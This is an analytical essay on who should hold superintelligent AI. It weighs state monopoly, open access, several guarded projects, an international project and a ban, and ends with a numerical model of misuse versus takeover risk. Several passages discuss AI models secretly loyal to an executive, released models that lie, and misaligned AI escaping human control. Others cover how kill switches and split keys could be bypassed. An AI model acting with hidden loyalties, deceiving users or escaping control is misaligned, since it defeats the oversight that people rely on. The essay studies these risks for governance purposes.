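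If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them not tied to any military, all signed a permission each week. The permission would cover every such chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. Any one of the three bodies could halt the world's largest AI systems, which is a lot of central power for a program about decentralization, but this power would not let them run models that nobody else has. Buterin considers both measures temporary, because he expects a laptop to do in five years what requires a supercomputer today.

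Even if defenses can keep up with attacks, d/acc requires only that people have the protective tools, not access to the model that designed them. A school can run an air filter without knowing which AI improved it. A government with a monopoly on superintelligence could design vaccines and give away the recipes, though Buterin would not want to depend on its goodwill. The personal assistant in his 2042 story runs on its owner's device, but a modest model could do that job.

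### Fair shares in the benefits

Barak worries that the few parties able to afford the largest AI systems could capture all the economic value those systems generate. Supporters of open models hope to prevent this through competition. In *We Must Open the Frontier* (September 2026), the Open Source Initiative backed a call for more American open models, which it expects to lower costs and give people local control. The journalist Ezra Klein has instead proposed a "public option", a government-developed model that would compete with private ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), which opposes the idea.

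Ordinary people can get a fair share of AI's benefits without holding the strongest models. Most people benefit from electricity without owning a power station, and a public dividend could go even to people who never use AI. Open weights would help mainly by lowering prices, because if any data center can run the same model, no provider can charge much more than its costs.

However, people who receive a share but have no power may lose that share. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested, while admitting deep uncertainty, that AI systems might one day hand out resources to people according to what the systems think is worth rewarding. Barak says this looks rather close to a benevolent dictator. Cheap access would not solve that problem, so anyone who shares his worry also needs the counterweight argument.

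### Cotra's duty to sell

Even if everyone can buy AI, the staff of the company that makes it may have something better. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) points out that Alpöge works at Anthropic, where he has access to the company's most advanced models and tools.

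In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) expects capability gaps between AI companies to become much larger if AI greatly speeds up AI research. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another. Suppose the capability of the best models, on some scale, doubles every year. A company with a three-month lead is then about 19% ahead. If AI shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes the company's models eight times as capable as its rivals'.

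A company that far ahead could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military. It could also sell to the army and the police, who would then depend on a model that might secretly obey the company's chief executive. Cotra suggests two rules to prevent this. Companies would have to let anyone buy any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would verify both.

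The duty to sell would limit how far insiders' AI can surpass what a newspaper, a bank or Congress can buy, without limiting how capable a company's AI can become or making anyone else a holder. Cotra cares about this gap because she expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. She is wary of keeping several companies level instead, because a tight race leaves less time for safety work.

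Some of the gap between AI companies and their customers would remain, because a company can run its own model at cost while customers pay full price, and its engineers can switch off safeguards that apply to everyone else. A company could also offer a model at a price so high that almost nobody would buy it, so the law would have to regulate prices or at least forbid the worst evasions.

The duty to sell would also give more people access to dangerous models sooner. A company can now use a new model internally for months while it tests the safeguards. Under Cotra's rule, it would have to sell the model immediately or stop using it until the safeguards were ready. A strict version of the rule would have forced Anthropic either to sell Mythos to everyone, despite its hacking skills, or to keep its own engineers from using it.

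Cotra doesn't estimate this risk, but it depends on the safeguards. Suppose a model has 100 million customers, and one in a million of them tries to use it for a mass-casualty attack. If the safeguards stop 99% of these 100 attackers, one gets through, and if they stop only 90%, ten do. Selling access is still safer than publishing the weights, because the provider can monitor requests and ban customers. A milder rule could start by limiting access to a variety of vetted buyers, such as auditors, universities and rival companies. This would preserve much of the counterweight with far fewer potential attackers, but somebody would have to decide who gets vetted.

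One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalization is more likely, with the president's officials controlling what models are trained to do and when companies release them. If so, a duty only on companies would not be enough. Congress would have to extend it to the government's own laboratories, and a government worried about proliferation would surely resist that.

American antitrust law offers a partial precedent. IBM leased most of its computers until a 1956 settlement with the Justice Department required it to offer them for sale as well. AEI's *On AI's 70th Birthday, a Warning About Excessive Regulation* treats this as a cautionary tale, though it says nobody can know whether the settlement slowed the development of AI. After the settlement, IBM's customers could own their machines, whereas under Cotra's rule a company's customers would still only be users.

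### The internet precedent

Konwinski's main precedent is the internet. Telephone and computer companies had strong incentives to build closed networks that they controlled. But Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let different networks exchange data, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Entrepreneurs could then start an online bookshop or a search engine without asking permission.

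Government rules helped by requiring the American telephone monopoly to let others connect to its network without discrimination. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* says this mattered more than anyone anticipated. But the government also limited ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, to organizations with Defense Department contracts, according to an opinion piece in The Hill, which claims that government control delayed the internet by as much as 17 years. That seems too harsh, because the Defense Department also paid for Cerf's work on the protocols. The history supports a publicly funded commons at least as well as it supports keeping the government out.

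The precedent of open internet protocols applies best to the question of who may build on top of AI. It supports, for example, letting customers move their work from one company's model to another's as easily as they change internet providers. It applies less well to the models themselves. A leading model costs billions to train, whereas a protocol is free to copy. Open networks helped computer worms and spam to spread, but a model might help someone design a pathogen, which no protocol could do.

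Open protocols also failed to keep power dispersed. Anyone can set up an email server, but Buterin observes that the fight against spam has left email to a few large providers, and that newcomers now find it very hard to compete. The publisher Tim O'Reilly was more optimistic in a December 2026 talk, where he said that technology alternates between open innovation and enclosure by the market, and that people eventually escape every enclosure (Tamari, 2026, *Tim O'Reilly keynote*). But a government that alone held superintelligence might be able to watch all its citizens and outthink them, which past monopolists could not do to their customers.

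### The encryption precedent

The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, and some people in technology expect restrictions on AI to look just as misguided in hindsight. US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies generally needed a license to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that a French student found a key by trial and error in 1995. Officials feared that criminals, terrorists and foreign governments would use stronger encryption to hide their communications.

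In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. The Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while government agencies kept spare keys for authorized wiretaps. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that people could use the chip's encryption while bypassing the spare-key system. Few people bought the chip, and in 2000 the government lifted most export restrictions on encryption.

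Much of this history supports broad access. An outside expert found a flaw that the chip's designers at the National Security Agency had missed. In 2015, long after the export policy ended, researchers discovered that attackers could still force many websites to use the weak export versions. Widespread encryption made online banking and shopping much safer. It has frustrated many police investigations, but has not caused a disaster that would make people regret allowing it.

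But encryption is mostly defensive. Each additional bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so going from 40 bits to 128 makes guessing about 300 trillion trillion times harder while barely slowing the user's computer. Criminals do use encryption to hide their messages or to lock a victim's files for ransom, but encryption can't break into the victim's network, whereas a general AI could. A model that finds software flaws helps engineers repair them and thieves exploit them, and much depends on who acts first.

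Buterin works on cryptography and agrees that people who opposed encryption, telephones and the printing press turned out to be wrong. But he thinks AI is different because it is a new type of mind that could overtake humans. PGP also illustrates a premise of the security case, that software can't be recalled once it has spread. Prosecutors could threaten Zimmermann, but they could not retrieve the copies. That was fortunate because PGP protects people's letters, but it would be terrible if the program designed weapons.

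### Commercial access and private power

If only three companies sell AI, they decide what it will do for everyone else, even if anyone can buy it. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* notes that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies, and that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

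Barak contrasts this with the early personal computer. In the 1970s, California's hardware hackers hoped that small, cheap machines would free people from large, expensive ones like IBM's, and their movement led to the Apple II. AI is moving in the opposite direction, because companies improve it by building ever larger data centers. Cotra's duty to sell might strengthen the leading company, since the police, banks and newspapers could all come to depend on its model.

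Buterin doubts that competition will fix this by itself. When he wrote in 2023, the share of Ethereum's network that relied on a program called Prysm had fallen from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people had worked to reduce it. He expects a balance among superintelligent AIs to be even less stable, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead so quickly that nothing could restore the balance.

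One remedy is to make AI companies serve customers and competitors on fair terms, as the telephone monopoly had to. When Congress tried to create competition in telecommunications in 1996, there was concern that established companies would use their control of essential facilities to shut out competitors, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). The paper recommends that AI regulators focus on how the owners of such facilities behave, because the technology changes too fast for regulators to specify technical details.

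A regulator with the power to make Anthropic serve a customer could probably also force it to cut customers off. Thierer would expect AI companies to capture such a regulator, as he thinks telecommunications companies captured theirs. Advocates of broad access therefore disagree about whether companies or officials are the greater danger.

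## The case for several holders, a shared project or no superintelligence

Some people reject both a state monopoly and broad access. A few companies could hold the strongest models under guard, a government could build its own models alongside regulated private ones, or several governments could run one project together. Humanity could also decide not to build superintelligence for now. Each proposal has to specify who holds the models, who can stop them, and what prevents a small group from taking control of the arrangement.

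| Arrangement | Who would hold the strongest models | Who could stop them | Main guard against capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several guarded projects | A few companies | Each company, or a regulator | Rivals that can expose abuses and take customers |
| Public option | The government and some companies | The government for its own models, regulators for the rest | Neither side depends wholly on the other |
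| Shared project | Several governments jointly | The member governments | No member can run the models alone |
| Prohibition | Nobody | Whoever enforces the ban | There is no superintelligence to capture |

### One project or several

In a Forethought research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask whether the West should have a single AGI project, comparing one project with several on racing, theft and the concentration of power. They define centralizing as merging the existing projects, or closing all but the leader, so that only one does pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. By this definition, five companies that needed a license for every large training run would still count as five projects.

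Companies racing to build AGI are under pressure to skimp on safety. Merging them into one project would remove much of this pressure, though teams inside it might still compete. Regulation could also reduce the pressure without a merger. Competition can also make AI safer, because companies may look for flaws in their rivals' systems or try to win customers with more trustworthy products.

The race with China would continue. Davidson and Hadshar think how bad it is depends mainly on the size of the American lead, since a country that is far ahead can slow down without losing. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and pooling its companies' chips would extend this to a year. It could then pause for nine months just before superintelligence, when safety work is especially valuable, and still come first. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, or blockade Taiwan to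 cut off America's supply of chips. The American project might also become slow and bureaucratic, and politicians who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it hard to call a pause. Davidson and Hadshar therefore can't tell whether a merger would make the race better or worse.

A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. But it would also be a more valuable target and might attract serious attacks earlier. It could even have more weak points than the companies it replaced. For example, if a project with 1,000 employees replaced three companies with 100 each, spies would have more people to bribe. Davidson and Hadshar expect a merger to protect better against less capable thieves than against China, which is very capable and would have the strongest motive.

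A reader who disagreed imagined a spy agency with a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. If there were three projects and the agency had to divide its efforts, its chance of stealing each model might fall to 33%, but it would still have about a 70% chance of stealing at least one. One of the authors answered another critic that several projects need only be secure enough, and that the government could probably protect two to five of them to a very high standard. This may be true, but "secure enough" is demanding if one stolen copy can spread everywhere and nobody can recall it.

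A merger would more clearly concentrate power. It would remove the rivals best able to discover a secret loyalty, and the rest of the world would probably get less access to advanced AI. The project would also be closer to the government, partly because a president has time to deal closely with one project but not with six.

The designers of a single project could try to limit its power by banning it from lobbying or investing in media companies and requiring it to sell access widely. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last. If one of five competing companies stopped serving newspapers, it would lose their business to the other four. Newspapers cut off by a monopolist would have no other supplier, and the officials who could enforce the duty to sell may be the ones who want to end it. A reader objected that a monopolist would still want revenue and could charge enormous prices.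 One of the two authors replied that it could earn the money by selling weaker models while keeping the best for itself.

Davidson and Hadshar find it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad" because of the concentration of power. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if, for example, only a single project can be made secure or regulators fail to restrain competing companies. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their critics' estimates, and they have not modeled how the risks trade off.

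The critics' most serious objection concerns an AI takeover, in which a misaligned system escapes human control. In one critic's version of Bostrom's urn, each project draws a ball that may be a misaligned AI. If each draw has an independent 5% chance of producing one, the total risk rises from 5% with one project to about 26% with six. The critic thinks a well-behaved AI built three months before a misaligned one would not help much, because destroying or extorting humans is easier than protecting them.

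An author replied that one good project might also save the rest, either by proving that ordinary training methods produce AI that seeks power or by finding and sharing a way to prevent this. Five projects of which two have solved the problem may be safer than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The critic doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors. The critic later added that several companies had released models that blatantly lie, and that many customers, including the critic, had used them anyway.

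The author agreed that this was some evidence against relying on customers and had already accepted that the argument could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. The case for several projects is therefore stronger for today's models than for superintelligence. The author now thinks two projects are probably better than either one or six.

Even two projects are a poor check on each other if one is far ahead. The note suggests requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips). The second rule goes further than Cotra's duty to sell because it creates new holders of the weights, each another target for thieves.

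The note also describes a compromise in which one project would do only pre-training and safety tests, while several private companies would adapt its models and sell access to them. This would end the race between Western companies to train the largest model, and customers could still choose between sellers. But all the sellers would depend on one supplier, whose staff would always have the newest model first.

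### A public option beside regulated companies

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024), Sitaraman and Pascal accept that the government needs powerful AI but do not want it to take over the industry. They propose that the government use its own engineers to build and run its own data centers and models, while private companies stay in business but are regulated like public utilities.

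They worry mainly that the government will depend on a few private companies. Elon Musk acknowledged withholding Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack, and they ask whether one person should be able to undermine American policy in this way. A government that can get AI from only two or three companies may also have to pay whatever those companies charge. With its own models, it could refuse a bad deal, and its engineers would be better at judging what the companies offer.

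The rules for private companies come from the history of railroads and telephones. Congress once banned railroads from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, because a railroad could ruin rival coal companies by overcharging them. Sitaraman and Pascal would similarly separate chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers. Google, which does all three, would presumably have to split up. Another rule would require these companies to serve all customers on equal terms.

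The paper also argues that if a superintelligence emerges, public employees in a classified facility should be the first to deal with it. They would be under less commercial pressure to release it, and the government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. This resembles the security case, except that private companies would keep building models too. The proposal also weakens the paper's argument that public AI would be accountable to Congress, the courts and the press, since all three have trouble overseeing classified projects.

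Critics say that the government would be too slow, and that public AI would cost too much and duplicate what companies already have. Sitaraman and Pascal respond that the government managed the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, and that public AI could pursue safety research and other public goods that companies neglect. But the efforts they describe were small and relied on private suppliers. The budget request for the Department of Energy's AI initiative, for example, was $455 million, while a leading model can cost billions to train.

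The more serious objection is that the government's dependence on companies can be useful. A company's refusal to help with an illegal order checks the government only if the government needs the company. Officials with an equally good model of their own can ignore the refusal. But they would also have less reason to seize a company's technology, as Hegseth threatened to do with Anthropic's. A public option therefore protects companies from the state better than it protects citizens. It also does little about proliferation, because it adds another holder.

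The 2026 debate about public ownership has mostly been about government shareholdings, which do not give the government a model of its own. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends such stakes for their "civic dividends".

### One project shared by several governments

A shared project would limit control of AGI and superintelligence to a small group without putting any one country in charge. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively calls this the most desirable of the feasible options. It proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because they are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later.

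Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes an international AGI project modeled on Intelsat, the organization that set up the first global network of communications satellites. It prefers Intelsat to the Manhattan Project as a precedent because AGI, like satellite communication, would have mainly commercial uses. The new organization would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Countries that stayed out but respected the limits would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty.

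Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or setting limits on what the AI may be loyal to, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The draft suggests ruling out loyalty to any single country or person.

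Physical and technical controls would back up the voting rules. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for all of them. The project would encrypt the weights and divide the key so that six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock a model. No government would be a holder, because none could run the model without permission from others. A new arrangement would replace this one within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

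Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the time limit matters because, if AI improves fast enough, the first AGI project could turn into a world government without anyone having planned it. The series also describes a milder alternative in which, when AI passed certain thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties.

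One argument for a coalition is that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a coalition's median leader is much less likely to want this than a leader chosen at random. Suppose 10% of leaders would abuse superintelligence. Putting one leader in charge would then carry a 10% risk of abuse, but the chance that five or more of nine leaders would abuse it is below one in a thousand, if their characters are independent. This argument works only if the countries have equal votes. If the United States had 52% of the votes, it would always have the median vote, so for ordinary decisions the coalition would be exactly as trustworthy as the American president.

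The rules for major decisions also have a gap. The plan reserves up to 23% of the shares for later buyers, including companies, which could not vote. If companies bought all of these shares, the United States would hold 52 of every 77 voting shares, or about 68%. That would exceed the two-thirds needed for a major decision, unless the treaty counted nonvoting shares in the total. The plan also requires six founders to agree, which would still restrain the United States, but the draft treaty omits this requirement.

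The hardware safeguards might also fail. A divided key protects a model in storage, but somebody has to unlock the weights to run it. American officials could seize a running copy in an American data center and disable the kill switch. Forethought admits that the United States might not accept foreign kill switches on its territory, and mentions a weaker version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips, which would leave the Americans with theirs. These safeguards would make a takeover visible and harmful to the United States, which might be enough to deter one while the partners still had other ways to retaliate.

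A stricter proposal, multi-sovereign deterrence, would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few monitored sites under an international body. The body would develop the strongest models but could use them only for a few purposes, such as safety research and defense. Member states could shut the chips down remotely if about 30% of them agreed, so with fifty members, any fifteen could stop the project. As a last resort, a powerful state could attack the sites by itself. This guards against capture by making the project much easier to stop than to misuse. But fifteen countries could also threaten a shutdown to extract concessions. And if the body's AI became able to defeat the shutdown mechanism, the members would have helped create the kind of monopoly they wanted to prevent.

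Both proposals assume that governments would agree to them. Forethought suggests that the founders could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if Washington refused, and that such threats would be more credible once leaders expected superintelligence soon. China would be harder to persuade. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected a plan that would have let America keep its bombs during the transition, and Beijing would have to accept something similar to join a project with an American majority. A reader of the 2024 note asked why there should not be one global project, and one author replied that cooperation between the United States and China seemed really unlikely. But the author also thought the argument for merging American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the argument for merging American ones, since no government can regulate both countries.

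A shared project would also be more bureaucratic than a national one, and more countries would be able to leak its secrets. Compared with regulated private companies, it would concentrate more power and might innovate less. The 2026 proposal's author has become "more hesitant" about it since first writing it, partly because AI may speed up its own development less than expected, and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

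### No superintelligence for now

If every possible holder of superintelligence is too dangerous, the remaining option is not to build it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons to avoid the race. Those who want the United States to build it first assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would create three dangers.

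One danger is war. A country that expects a rival's superintelligence project to defeat its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the rival's data centers before the project succeeds. Good security would not solve this, because a country that can't steal the technology has more reason to destroy it. Another danger is losing control of the AI. To give one country a decisive advantage over all others and their AI systems, the AI would probably have to improve very suddenly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.

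The last danger is that winning the race could end the winner's own democracy, which the race was supposed to protect. If superintelligence can defeat every foreign army, the few people who control it may also be able to defeat everyone else in their own country. They might be a company's executives, the project's leader or part of the national security establishment. A race makes this danger worse because the project has to move fast and in secret, with no public input. Aschenbrenner trusts American courts, laws and generals to restrain the government, but they can do so only while no faction is strong enough to ignore the rest.

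Katzke and Futerman call such a race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Many people instead think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a country scores 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. It should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Even imperfect inspections could provide this much confidence.

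The result depends heavily on the value assigned to winning alone. If that value is 9 instead of 2, a country needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival won't race before it holds back too. If it is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give it a low value partly because the winner might lose its democracy. But presidents and party leaders decide whether to race, and one who expects to control the superintelligence might welcome that outcome. The risk to democracy is therefore a good reason for citizens to oppose a race, but it is much less likely to deter their leaders.

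Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about detecting cheaters. Arms control often fails because inspections that would reveal cheating would also reveal other military secrets. With current methods, however, a superintelligence project would need data centers large enough for satellites to see, and inspectors could largely leave ordinary civilian AI alone. Katzke and Futerman concede that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

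The public campaign for a ban makes fewer assumptions about strategy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the demand. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The text on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' page *Say No To Reckless AI* also calls for off-switches and a ban on AI that can replicate or improve itself, and has a separate section on avoiding the concentration of power.

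In September 2026, leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation required practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition promoted by popular online video creators, asks more modestly for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

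### What the enforcer of a ban would need

A ban on superintelligence needs an enforcer, but at first the enforcer would need much less power than a state monopoly does. The security case is that only stronger AI can police superintelligent rivals. But if nobody has superintelligence yet, inspectors could enforce much of the ban by counting advanced chips, visiting large data centers and protecting whistleblowers. They would also need some way to punish violations, such as cutting off violators' supply of chips.

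The inspectors' job would grow as training required less computation. Suppose they start with the threshold in Forethought's draft treaty, 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations per training run. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, inspectors would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> after five years to catch equally capable models. They would be watching far more organizations by then, and might also have to restrict research on algorithms. A ban that lasted for decades could require the kind of surveillance Bostrom described, unless it also slowed the research that reduces the computation needed for training.

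Enforcing a ban against a country is harder than enforcing it against a company. Katzke and Futerman quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a ban, who wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike. They think such threats would rarely be necessary, because no rational government would cheat if it trusted the others even a little. This seems too hopeful about leaders who want superintelligence for themselves. Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start the war the ban is meant to prevent, so a ban would depend on the consent of both Washington and Beijing.

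The body that enforces a ban on superintelligence could itself become dangerous. One critic of the 2024 Forethought note points out that a global ban amounts to central control over AI even if democracies write the rules. Still, inspectors who can only close data centers have much less power than officials who can run a superintelligence. The greatest risk is that the enforcer would secretly build a superintelligence itself. To prevent this, the inspectors could come from rival countries, and the rules could cover armies and intelligence agencies, as Buterin's proposed chip controls would.

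A ban on superintelligence would also leave existing AI in place. It would not rule out an AI-enabled coup, because a government could still use systems as capable as human experts to replace disobedient soldiers and officials. If scientists and the public eventually decided that superintelligence was safe to build, they would still have to choose who should hold it.

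## Why the cases give different answers: a worked example

A small calculation shows how people who accept the same facts about superintelligence can still disagree about how many parties should hold it. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured any of them.

### Adding the two risks

Suppose n parties hold superintelligent AI, and each independently has probability p of causing a catastrophe over, say, the next twenty years, whether through malice, carelessness or losing control of the AI. The probability that none of them does is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. We call this the misuse risk, though it includes accidents.

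The other risk is that someone seizes lasting control. Suppose a lone holder would do this with probability t, and that rivals check one another, so the risk with n holders is t/n. The table uses p = 1% and t = 10%.

| Holders | Misuse risk | Takeover risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
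| 50 | 39.5% | 0.2% | 39.7% |

The sum treats a catastrophe and a takeover as equally bad. It is a score for comparing arrangements, not the exact chance that something goes wrong, because both could happen.

Two planners could accept every number in the table and still give a government opposite advice if one counts only misuse and the other counts only takeover. The first would want one holder, and the second would want as many as possible. A planner who counts both risks equally would choose three.

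When the misuse risk is small, the best number of holders is about the square root of t/p, which here is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. The misuse risk is then roughly n × p, so adding one holder raises it by about p and lowers the takeover risk by about t/n². These effects balance when n² = t/p.

One holder is safer than two only if t is less than about twice p. If t is 10%, p must be above 5%. So a supporter of monopoly who accepts this setup must think the typical holder is quite likely to cause a catastrophe, or that a government with a monopoly on superintelligence is quite unlikely to abuse it.

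Reasonable people could easily disagree about p by a factor of a hundred. One holder is best if p is 10%, and ten holders are best if p is 0.1%.

Open weights could create far more holders than the table covers. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models how long civilizations would last if thousands or millions of individuals could end them. If a million people each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, the total risk would be 0.1% a year. With a one-in-a-million chance each, it would be 63%. Giving everyone a copy is therefore tolerable only if almost nobody could cause a catastrophe with it.

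### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose new holders also spread defenses, by designing vaccines or repairing software, so that each holder's p falls to 1%/n. The misuse risk then stays at about 1% however many holders there are, so adding holders always lowers the sum. With ten, it is only 2.0%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the spread of powerful AI as alarming if a single misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, but possibly protective if many well-behaved systems can pool their defenses. More holders are always better only if defenses improve quickly enough, though. If p falls only to 1%/√n, the best number of holders is seven or eight.

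More holders could also make each holder more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyzes firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and finds that each firm puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms grows. If p were 1% with one holder, 2% with two and 3% with three, the best number would be two, with a sum of 9.0%.

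They also find a critical number of firms above which companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. The companies keep going because, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well try to win. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can make AGI safer, because it can then invest in both safety and speed. This supports having few developers, but it doesn't apply to those who hold a model without racing to build one, such as a hospital that downloads finished weights.

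If rivals don't check one another, the takeover risk stays at 10% and one holder is best. The risk could even rise to 27% if three holders each had an independent 10% chance of seizing power. Political scientists had a similar argument about whether more nuclear powers make war more or less likely. Berkowitz (1985), in *Proliferation, Deterrence, and the Likelihood of Nuclear War*, concluded that both sides are probably right some of the time, depending mainly on how well nuclear powers can deter one another.

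The best number of holders also depends on how bad the planner thinks a takeover would be compared with a catastrophe. If they think it would be only a tenth as bad, perhaps because they expect the new rulers to be generous, the weighted risk is 2.0% with one holder and 2.5% with two, so one is best. If they think it would be ten times as bad, perhaps because it could last forever, the best number is about ten.

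Finally, a government may not be able to limit the AI to one holder. If at least five parties will get the AI through leaks whatever the government does, the lowest available sum is 6.9%. Commercial incentives also bring in new holders. Forethought points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can enter the market and still cover its costs. A government that wanted a monopoly would have to keep such competitors out.

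The formula assumes that thieves are as careful as the government and able to restrain it, which leads to an odd result. If two thieves copied a monopolist's model, the sum would fall from 11.0% to 6.3%, so the theft would seem to make the world safer. If instead one thief had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and stayed in hiding, restraining nobody, the sum would rise to about 16%.

### The unilateralist's curse

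A model similar to the misuse formula applies when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who could each take some action alone. Each estimates how good the action would be for everyone, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, a group is more likely than one person to include somebody who overestimates its value enough to go ahead. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

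In the paper's main example, the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it have a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. The paper also gives the example of Thomas Austin, who in 1859 brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

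Giving superintelligence only to well-meaning parties would therefore not remove the misuse risk. A laboratory might publish the weights of a model that can design viruses because it believes vaccine researchers need the model, even if nineteen other laboratories had decided this was too dangerous.

The curse is weaker for people who know about it. As the essay *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* explains, a researcher's decision to publish a risky paper matters only if everyone else has decided against it, and they probably had a reason. Suppose 15 researchers are considering a harmful paper, and each has a 75% chance of judging it correctly. If they all follow their own impressions, there is a 99% chance that someone publishes it. In the essay's solution, a researcher who likes the paper publishes it with a probability of only about 15%, which reduces the chance of publication to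 about 43%. A majority vote would reduce it to less than 2%.

These remedies require people to know roughly how many others are in the same position and to care about the common good, so they would not stop a terrorist. But institutions can help even when individuals reason badly. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, doubts that a single city would start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, because countries are used to negotiating about such things. He thinks the curse matters most for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions.

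Acting alone can also be valuable. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. But they argue that a wider vote might have favored Ellsberg, and that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures. Likewise, nobody else could stop an independent holder of superintelligence from releasing a dangerous model or exposing a planned coup.

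### What counting holders leaves out

The misuse formula assumes that the holders' risks are independent. If the holders all run copies of the same AI, the copies may share a flaw. In the extreme case where either every copy causes a catastrophe or none does, the misuse risk is 1% for any number of holders. This favors broad access, but a shared flaw could also stop the holders from checking one another. For example, if ten copies were all secretly loyal to one chief executive, they would provide no more protection than a single copy.

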